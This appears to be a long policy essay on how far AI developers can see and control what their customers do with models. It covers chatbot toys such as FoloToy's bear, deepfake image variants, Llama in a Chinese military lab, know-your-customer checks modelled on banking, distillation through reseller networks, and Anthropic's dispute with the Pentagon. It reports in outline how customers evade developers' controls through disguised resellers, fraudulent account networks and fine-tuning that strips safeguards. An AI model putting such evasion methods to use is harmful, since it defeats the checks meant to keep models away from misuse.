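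The next day OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, Futurism reported. FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only the bear, then withdrew all its products.

One day is a quick response, but OpenAI acted only after PIRG had published, and the public timeline does not show how long the bear had been able to give such answers. OpenAI says that it runs classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. The classifiers may have missed the bear's conversations, or flagged them without anyone suspending the account. PIRG's testers may also have been the first people to steer the bear that way. In any of these cases, a test before the toy went on sale could have caught the problem, and OpenAI, like anyone else, could have bought the toy and talked to it.

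FoloToy resumed sales later that month after what it called a "full week" of review and testing. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reported the return on 28 November. Landymore found that FoloToy's web portal now let owners choose between two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The headline said OpenAI had restored access, but neither company had confirmed this.

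Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) reported in December that, according to PIRG, the Kumma bear no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. The publicity evidently did some good, whichever model the bear was using.

PIRG returned to the question in March 2026. OpenAI told the group that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, sets out the possible explanations:

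- FoloToy was lying about the model.
- It had opened a new account under another name, which would have been easy, because OpenAI had asked PIRG's own testers no substantive questions when they signed up.
- It was running one of the open-weight models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

The first would mean that FoloToy had been deceptive, the second that the suspension had failed, and the third that no suspension could have worked. Parents could not tell which was true. OpenAI was better placed to find out, but Landymore reports that it would not give a meaningful clarification.

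OpenAI had also said that it was the toymakers' responsibility to "keep minors safe" and away from unsuitable content. This is partly fair, because the toymaker designs the product, chooses the model and can test the finished toy. But OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, and it knowingly supplied several companies that put its models into toys for children. OpenAI itself decided whether to supply them and what checks to make first. By the standard of Rubel and colleagues, an honest account would have to explain that decision as well as FoloToy's mistakes.

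Google had a stricter written rule, which barred developers from using its AI in products meant for minors. PIRG still found at least five toys online that were advertised as running on Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, but Google could have found them with a web search.

### A supplier that could not find its customer

The Ars Technica article also covers a talking bunny made by Alilo. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, and was investigating whether the company was sending traffic through OpenAI's API. Looking for a company's own domain is a weak check, because requests can also come from a rented server or through a reseller. If OpenAI could not tell whether it supplied the bunny, it could not identify a customer to suspend.

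Nearly a year later, Alilo's bunny was one of seven toys in PIRG's next round of tests. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the bunny and a $120 panda made by GoLabs both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a quick check might have found nothing wrong.

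On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's chatbot toys. The advocacy group Fairplay said that by 3 December Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Alilo and GoLabs (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon said that sellers of such toys must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay replied that Amazon had missed a few toys.

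One of the eight brands was Contixo, whose plush cat had described massacres and gang rape to testers from NBC News. The toy's advertising promised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the cat after NBC contacted them. Amazon was still selling it in mid-November and had removed it by early December.

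Outsiders found the problem in each of these cases, and the retailers acted under pressure. But unlike OpenAI, the retailers knew which product they were selling and could remove it without first working out whose model was inside. The toymakers can look for other shops, but losing Amazon just before Christmas probably hurts a small brand more than losing one of several interchangeable models.

### Fifty days at Microsoft

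In the third case the customer was large and well known to its supplier. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In May, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It ordered a second review after the Guardian's report. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had switched off certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

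Journalists found this breach, and Microsoft took fifty days to act on it. Smith said that, because of its privacy commitments, the company had not read the customer's files. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

A supplier may have good reasons never to open a customer's files, but its billing records weaken the common defense that it could not see what the customer was doing. These records cannot prove misuse, but they can give the supplier reason to question the customer.

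In all three cases the developer or supplier acted, if it acted at all, only after an outsider had publicized the problem. Three cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and a developer that quietly suspends a toymaker before anyone complains doesn't make the news. Anthropic or OpenAI could fill this gap by publishing how many business customers they have suspended and how many of those suspensions began with their own monitoring.

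### Variants on a hosting site

With open weights, the developer has no account to suspend. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured one result by searching the public descriptions of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face for variants tuned to produce pictures of a particular real person. It found almost 35,000, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022.

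About 96 per cent of the variants depicted women. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many descriptions suggested that the variants were meant for making sexual images without consent. Most makers started from Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open image models. They often used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power and stores its changes in a small separate file instead of altering the original model. Making a variant this way can take as few as 20 pictures of the target and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

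The variants averaged about 430 downloads each, though a few popular files probably account for much of the total. The study counts files and downloads, not how many images people made or how many women suffered as a result. Someone may download the same file several times or use a single download to make thousands of images. The count also excludes privately shared variants.

Hosting sites are better able to enforce their rules than the original developers, because they can delete a file and close the uploader's account. The variants already violated the sites' terms when the researchers counted them, so the ban alone had achieved little. Later in May 2025, Civitai prohibited all models of real people's likenesses. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that the company did this under pressure from its card payment processors. By July, 404 Media had found that users had moved more than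 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

Civitai's ban presumably reduced casual use, since people now had to know where to look, but it did not recall any copies. The payment firms, like the toy retailers, had power because they controlled something the seller could not easily replace. The base models' developers had already given up any comparable power.

### Llama in a Chinese military laboratory

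Meta's usage policy for Llama forbids military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, from an early version of the model. They had fine-tuned it for conversation and question-answering on military subjects. In their paper, published that June, the researchers did not say whether the army was using the system. They had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, a small amount for a language model.

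Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It added that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Both statements may well be true, but neither was a remedy, and Meta had little prospect of enforcing its licence against a foreign army.

As in the toy cases, outsiders brought the use to public attention. The breach was unusually easy to find because the researchers named the model in a published paper. A military laboratory that wanted secrecy would have left the name out.

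A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. Meta could grant exceptions to its policy to users it approved of, but it had no way to enforce the policy against others.

### Decisions before release

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards trained into a model. Before releasing open weights, a developer therefore has to ask what the model will be able to do once somebody has removed its safeguards. The developer can test this by removing them itself. If the result looks too dangerous, it can keep the weights private, publish a smaller model, or try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous skill.

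Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, tried the last of these with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, and that its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reduced the new model's gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

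A likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills. A model that can find bugs in a large codebase can also find the ones that let intruders in, and Moonshot could hardly remove programming ability from a model it sells to programmers.

The method may work better for knowledge that is easier to separate from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models on text after filtering out material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

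Moonshot voluntarily gave up some performance to make misuse harder, but it also released a model that it knew from test scores was far better at hacking than its last one. If someone uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to break into a hospital's network, Moonshot will not be able to claim that it was unaware of the model's abilities, though it will be able to say truthfully that it could not see or stop the attack.

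## Know-your-customer rules in banking and in AI

A bank has to find out who its customers are and turn away anyone it cannot identify. American AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much to ask their customers. Several now verify some of them, but an identity check would have done little to help the developer in the tenancy case. The software firm was who it claimed to be, and the developer needed to know what the firm was selling.

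### How a bank checks a customer

Suppose the same software firm wants a business bank account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments coordinate their rules against money laundering, sets the global standards. It tells countries to forbid anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names, so the bank begins by identifying the firm. In the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the bank must collect an identifying number and form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity.

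The bank also has to check the people behind the firm. Better Regulation's *Customer and beneficial owner identification, verification and risk profiling* (2020) reproduces guidance that extends the checks to anyone acting for the customer and to its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. American rules generally count anyone who holds 25 per cent or more of the firm as a beneficial owner. Without these checks, someone whom every bank had refused could set up a company and send an employee to open the account.

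Next the bank rates the risk. A firm that sells subscriptions to landlords in one city would probably rate low, while one that moves cash between countries with weak controls would rate high and face more questions. The bank compares the account's activity with what the firm told it. If the firm said it expected $40,000 a month in card payments and starts receiving $900,000 in cash, somebody at the bank should ask why. If the answer is unconvincing, the bank reports its suspicion to the authorities without telling the firm.

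Finally, CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean task force's copy of the global standard, requires a bank that cannot complete its checks to refuse the account or end any existing relationship. The bank should also consider reporting the customer. These rules remove most of the benefit of not asking. A bank that never learns who owns the software firm cannot keep the firm's business and later plead ignorance, because not knowing the owner already obliged it to turn the firm away.

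### What the banking rules have achieved

Nobody has a good measure of how much crime these rules prevent. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The estimate is rough because it compares patchy seizure records with a guess at the total, and it doesn't count any criminals whom the checks deterred.

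Banks review many transactions for each one that law enforcement follows up. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

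However, investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. In a 2020 study, the US Government Accountability Office found that more than 70 per cent of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used such reports in their investigations.

Identity fraud also remains common despite the checks. Coin Center's *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT programs* quotes official figures that link $212 billion to identity-related suspicious activity in 2021, and as much as $394 billion by 2023. Coin Center is a cryptocurrency advocacy group and has reasons to criticize the rules. The sums are amounts that banks found suspicious, which may differ greatly from what criminals stole, and they could have risen because banks became more watchful.

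The cost of compliance falls more heavily on small banks. Across 11 banks that the GAO examined, complying with the main American law against money laundering cost between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. This was about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to give a reliable average, but one would expect this pattern because a small bank needs much the same software and training as a large one.

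Some honest customers lose access to banking altogether. When the GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border, about 80 per cent had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. The survey could not show how many of those customers had done nothing wrong. In the World Bank's 2017 global survey, about a fifth of adults without an account said they lacked the necessary documents. Respondents could give several reasons, so missing documents may not have been the only barrier.

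The evidence therefore supports these rules more as a way to create records than as a way to stop crime. The records also reflect what governments wanted to find. *Follow the Money* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) criticizes customer checks for focusing on money laundering and ignoring the direct harm scams do to consumers. Checks on AI customers could miss harms in a similar way. A developer that asked only about hackers and hostile governments would approve the tenant-screening firm.

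### Identity checks for cloud customers

Researchers first applied the banking model to the chips that AI runs on. Training a powerful model takes thousands of specialized chips, which many firms rent from cloud companies. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify the customers who rent the most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the resulting checks, which would cover a customer's beneficial owners, key staff and stated purpose. The cloud company would count the hours of chip time each customer used and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. It would not need to read the customer's data or code.

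A customer can get around this by using several suppliers. Suppose the threshold is 1 million chip-hours and the first warning comes at half that. A customer who needs 1.2 million chip-hours can buy 400,000 from each of three companies without triggering a warning. The companies could prevent this only by pooling their records or by reporting them to someone who combines them.

The US government came close to requiring part of this scheme. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. A draft rule of January 2024 covered both, and would have required cloud companies to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses from foreign customers and to make sure their foreign resellers did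 the same.

The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the department could still finish the rule on identity checks without a new order. Ansari calls the 2023 order a functional precedent for KYC in computing. That seems generous, since cloud companies never had to carry out the checks under it.

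Egan and Heim's broader scheme remains a proposal. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) note that a Washington think tank judged cloud KYC incompatible with privacy rules, and they doubt that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs one of the largest clouds. They do see a use for verified identities, however. If a classifier flags possibly dangerous content and the account's computing use also jumps, the cloud company might be justified in opening selected logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's known, legitimate business.

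### What developers ask and what they keep

Selling access to a finished model differs from renting out chips for months, because a developer may have to serve millions of small accounts, many sending automated requests. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon manage this access, based on their documentation as of 22 May 2026. All four can link requests to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from full know-your-customer checks. A password or key confirms that the same account is being used, but it may reveal little about the person or company using it.

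Some developers go further. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to supply a government-issued identity document before using certain advanced models through the API. Ansari reports that Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances, and that Google has a separate consent procedure for customers who want designated advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Concentrating these checks on the most capable models makes sense if the worry is a cyberattack, but less sense for uses such as ranking tenants, which do not take an especially capable model.

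For ordinary API customers, access often grows with spending. OpenAI's usage tiers start at $5 in payments, and the highest requires $1,000. Payment gives the AI developer a card or bank account to trace, but it does not show what the customer is building. OpenAI had not asked the toy bear's testers what they were building.

How long a developer keeps its logs limits what it can find out later. The table applies the retention periods in Ansari's study to a refused applicant who complains 45 or 75 days after the model scored her.

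| Arrangement | Retention for abuse monitoring | Complaint on day 45 | Complaint on day 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 30 days | Logs gone | Logs gone |
| OpenAI, modified monitoring or zero retention | No customer content | Nothing to read | Nothing to read |
| Google, designated advanced models | 60 days | Logs may remain | Logs gone |
| Google, standard | 90 days | Logs may remain | Logs may remain |

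An applicant could easily need more than a month to learn that a model had scored her and which company had built it. By then, OpenAI might no longer be able to reconstruct what its model had received.

A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to insist on zero retention, and a developer that refused might lose customers whose data most needs protecting. But both sides know in advance what they are giving up, so a developer that agrees not to keep the content can ask more questions beforehand. It can still run automatic checks on requests as they arrive, and it keeps billing records. These would not contain the applicant's name, but they would show how heavily the software firm was using the model, as Microsoft's records did for the Israeli military.

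### Customers behind other customers

A developer that sells model access through a reseller can know the reseller well and still not know who is using the model. Banks face the same difficulty when they handle payments for a foreign bank's customers. International standards require them to assess the foreign bank's controls, rather than interview every one of its customers. For some accounts, they must also be satisfied that the foreign bank has checked the people using the account and can supply the details on request.

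Developers could ask the same of resellers. The reseller would keep each user's name and attach a stable code to that user's requests. The developer could then recognize a suspicious pattern without learning who was behind it, and ask for the name if it had good reason. This would work only with resellers willing to cooperate.

Anthropic had already tried to restrict one kind of intermediary based on who owned it. Its terms excluded customers in China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that firms from excluded regions were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from those regions, as RTÉ reported that September. Large Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies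 majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic's ownership test follows the banking idea of a beneficial owner, but with a higher threshold. A Singapore company with a 45 per cent Chinese shareholder would pass, even if the other shares were spread so widely that this shareholder could control the company. An American bank would have to identify anyone who owned 25 per cent. Both thresholds work only if somebody checks the ownership records, because a company that wants access is unlikely to volunteer them.

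Other resellers exist to get round such rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its traffic with requests from unrelated customers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. If a network of that size sent 2 million requests a day, each account would send only 100 on average, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer.

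### The accusation against six Chinese firms

Resellers became a matter of national policy in the United States on 8 September 2026, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The three security agencies accept that it can be legitimate, but allege that these firms did it on an industrial scale and in breach of the developers' terms, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

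The six firms allegedly gained access by several routes. They bought it through cloud companies, aggregators that automatically hid details about users, and a grey market of "transfer stations" that disguised where requests came from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. When a developer blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another.

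China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Its spokesperson said that distillation was a common and neutral technique, that some American firms had distilled Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

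The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, which the agencies themselves do not condemn. But its reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the claim that matters for KYC, which is that the firms had hidden who they were.

The American account has weaknesses too. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These details suggest that the agencies did not check the lists very carefully, though they do not refute the accusation.

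Other reports are consistent with the advisory. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made similar accusations early in 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all had a commercial interest in the matter, and much of the evidence is presumably in logs that outsiders cannot see.

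If Anthropic's account is right, a developer that is determined enough can sometimes identify who is using its model through a reseller. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A huge campaign is easier to detect than one landlord's software, and Anthropic had its own product to protect. Still, a developer that has traced a competitor through thousands of false accounts cannot plausibly claim that it can see nothing beyond its direct customer.

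The agencies recommend that developers watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky when traffic is mixed. If the tenant-screening firm had innocently bought access from the same reseller, the developer might deliberately give it worse answers, and an applicant could lose a flat because of a defence aimed at someone else. Unlike a banned customer, the firm may not know that anything has happened, and so can't appeal.

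### Privacy, small firms and stolen keys

Reading people's requests to a model is much more intrusive than monitoring their payments. Ansari considers it legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unclear whether privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

Governments may also find new uses for information that companies collected for another reason. According to KPMG, a 2026 American executive order called for stronger customer checks at banks because of risks it associated with people who lack permission to work and with their employers. Customers who showed a bank their identity documents to comply with money-laundering rules might not have expected this to help with immigration enforcement. AI developers would hold even more revealing records, since people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics.

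This is a strong argument against reading everything or demanding a passport from every user, but a weaker one against asking a business what its product does. The developer could have learned, without seeing any applicant's file, that the software firm screened tenants.

Small firms have a fair complaint about cost. A thorough check that cost a developer $200 would hardly matter on a $100,000 contract, but it would make a $5 account pointless. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing or entry requirements for AI organisations may favour established companies, and the concern seems realistic given the GAO's figures for small banks. Banking standards partly address the problem by exempting many one-off transactions below 15,000 dollars or euros. An AI developer could similarly let people experiment freely and ask about purpose only when a product reaches many users or affects decisions about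 housing, credit or work. Spending alone would be a poor trigger for these questions, because scoring a rental application might cost a few cents.

Stolen credentials defeat a check made only when an account opens. Coin Center observes that criminals use them to get into bank accounts, and the intruders Microsoft sued in 2024 used keys stolen from paying customers. The developer's file on such a customer still accurately describes a real company, and only a change in the traffic shows that somebody else has taken over the account. Monitoring is therefore as important as the original check, and zero data retention makes monitoring harder.

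Ansari rates account identification and tracing as adequate against a deployer with few resources but inadequate against a state that runs models on its own servers. These ratings are Ansari's judgements and are not based on trials, but the second rating is hard to dispute.

Know-your-customer checks don't work for developers of open-weight models when people can download and run the models without becoming customers. Strict checks on API customers could push some of them towards these models. Cloud companies could still question those who rent large numbers of chips, but a small firm running a downloaded model on its own computer would not face these checks. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, abilities that a disguised customer extracts from a closed model can also reappear in a model that a company gives away.

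### What the developer's file would show

The refused applicant currently cannot check the developer's claim that it could not have known its model was ranking tenants. Under know-your-customer rules, a regulator could ask the developer for its file on the software firm.

If the file contained a signed statement that the firm made software for scheduling repairs, and nothing in the traffic suggested otherwise, the developer would have a good defence. If the firm had written "tenant screening" on the form, the developer's statement would be false. If nobody had asked, the statement might be true, but the developer would have broken the rules by opening the account. An honest developer also benefits, because it can prove that a customer deceived it.

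The file would also help a court decide what the developer knew. It would not correct the applicant's score, and the developer could use it as an excuse. Goemans and colleagues worry that rules for organisations may become a formality. A developer could collect thousands of completed forms that nobody read, then cite them as proof of its care. A regulator would therefore need to check both whether the developer had asked and what it did after the software firm wrote "tenant screening".

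## Military use through a contractor: the Claude case

Anthropic knew who its military customer was but could not see what the customer did with its model. In early 2026 the company refused to drop two written limits on how the military could use the model, and the US government responded by trying to shut it out of defence work. Two courts have disagreed about whether the government broke the law. The public still doesn't know what the model did in the raid that made the dispute public.

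### A raid and a question

Claude reached the American military's classified networks through a contractor. In late 2024 Anthropic made it available on a platform run by Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts, that could handle information classified up to "secret". Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. The Claude Gov models followed in March 2025, and that July the Department of War awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

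On 3 January 2026, US special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. No Americans died, but Venezuela and Cuba said they lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel. On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US forces had used Claude. Two sources told the news site Axios the same, adding that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as beforehand (Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). Axios could not confirm what role Claude played. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

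Anthropic said it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation. It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies and that it worked closely with its partners to ensure this.

According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official then said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with the department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) cites a report that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon about it. If so, the Pentagon's account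 depends partly on how the Palantir executive interpreted the Anthropic executive's tone.

The lawsuits that followed narrowed this disagreement but did not settle it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. In the Washington appeal, Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but it also submitted press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir. The two executives' actual words remain unconfirmed.

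Both sides agree that the contract allowed the use. Michael wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before it took any action that the company had no objection. Gioino reported that Anthropic also banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses, which could have made the gunfire a breach. The California court's account of the military terms mentions no such ban. It describes a policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. So the Pentagon was objecting to a question about a use it believed it was entitled to.

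A source also told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so its confidence presumably came from what the department and its contractors had told it.

### Two limits and "all lawful purposes"

The department and Anthropic began arguing over terms before the raid. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human supervision. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

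The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. If every supplier added its own rules, a commander would have to know which company's model each system used before giving an order.

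The Pentagon also had practical objections. The administration official told Axios that the two limits left considerable grey area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a vendor. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer facing an incoming attack can hardly wait for a company to answer the phone. The department also said it wanted neither of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this view, the limits gave a company a veto without preventing anything the department planned to do.

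Amodei wrote publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, and that Anthropic knew from its own testing how the model failed. A tyre company makes a similar judgement when it refuses to sell its car tyres for use on aircraft.

His argument about surveillance was different. He thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. This worry has a precedent. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US government defended its bulk collection of phone records by arguing that the records had less legal protection than the calls themselves. People had to search those records, whereas an AI system could map the contacts and habits of everyone in them.

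The appeal to elected government is strong against a supplier that wants to approve operations, but weaker against one that declines to sell for certain purposes. Governments normally buy from willing sellers and go elsewhere when they dislike the terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's argument about weapons is technical and might no longer hold if models improve. Its argument about surveillance is mostly a political judgement. An AI company has no special authority to make that judgement for the country, but it has the right to argue for it and to refuse the work.

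Both limits are less clear than they sound. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, said the Pentagon may have complained about grey areas because nobody can define surveillance properly once AI can search everything, or because officials wanted the forbidden uses and preferred not to say so.

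Asaro also pointed to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly generate long lists of targets for a person to approve. Such a system could comply with a ban on fully autonomous weapons even if the person approved each target in a few seconds. That person would be much like the letting clerk with four hundred scores to check. Anthropic could not have seen whether anyone was using Claude this way.

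### What other developers accepted

By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary safeguards for Pentagon work on unclassified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes" on classified networks too. An official told Axios that one of the three companies had agreed to this and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. According to Gioino, only xAI had accepted.

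OpenAI announced its own classified deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows use for all lawful purposes but prohibits use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons clause applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change of policy would not weaken the clause.

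| Developer | Response to "all lawful purposes" | Limits it kept | How it could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Only if the customer or a contractor told it |
| OpenAI | Accepted, with stated exclusions | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions | Its own safety systems in the cloud and staff with security clearance |
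| Google | Still negotiating in February 2026 | Some restrictions, according to Gioino | No public account |
| xAI | Accepted by February 2026 | None reported | No public account |

Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company was losing.

Anthropic had firmer limits but no way to see whether the military kept to them. OpenAI, if its account is accurate, accepted more flexible wording but kept some ability to see how its models are used. OpenAI's arrangement could be the better one, but that depends on what happens when the company and the department disagree. Suppose OpenAI's software flags a request to search a commercial database for the movements of a million Americans. OpenAI might regard this as mass surveillance, while the department's lawyers conclude that it is legal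 because the government bought the data. OpenAI would then have to either block a use that its customer considers lawful or allow it, and no public case shows which it would do.

### The designation

On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Officials had mostly kept that label for foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

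Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

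Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

### Two courts, two statutes

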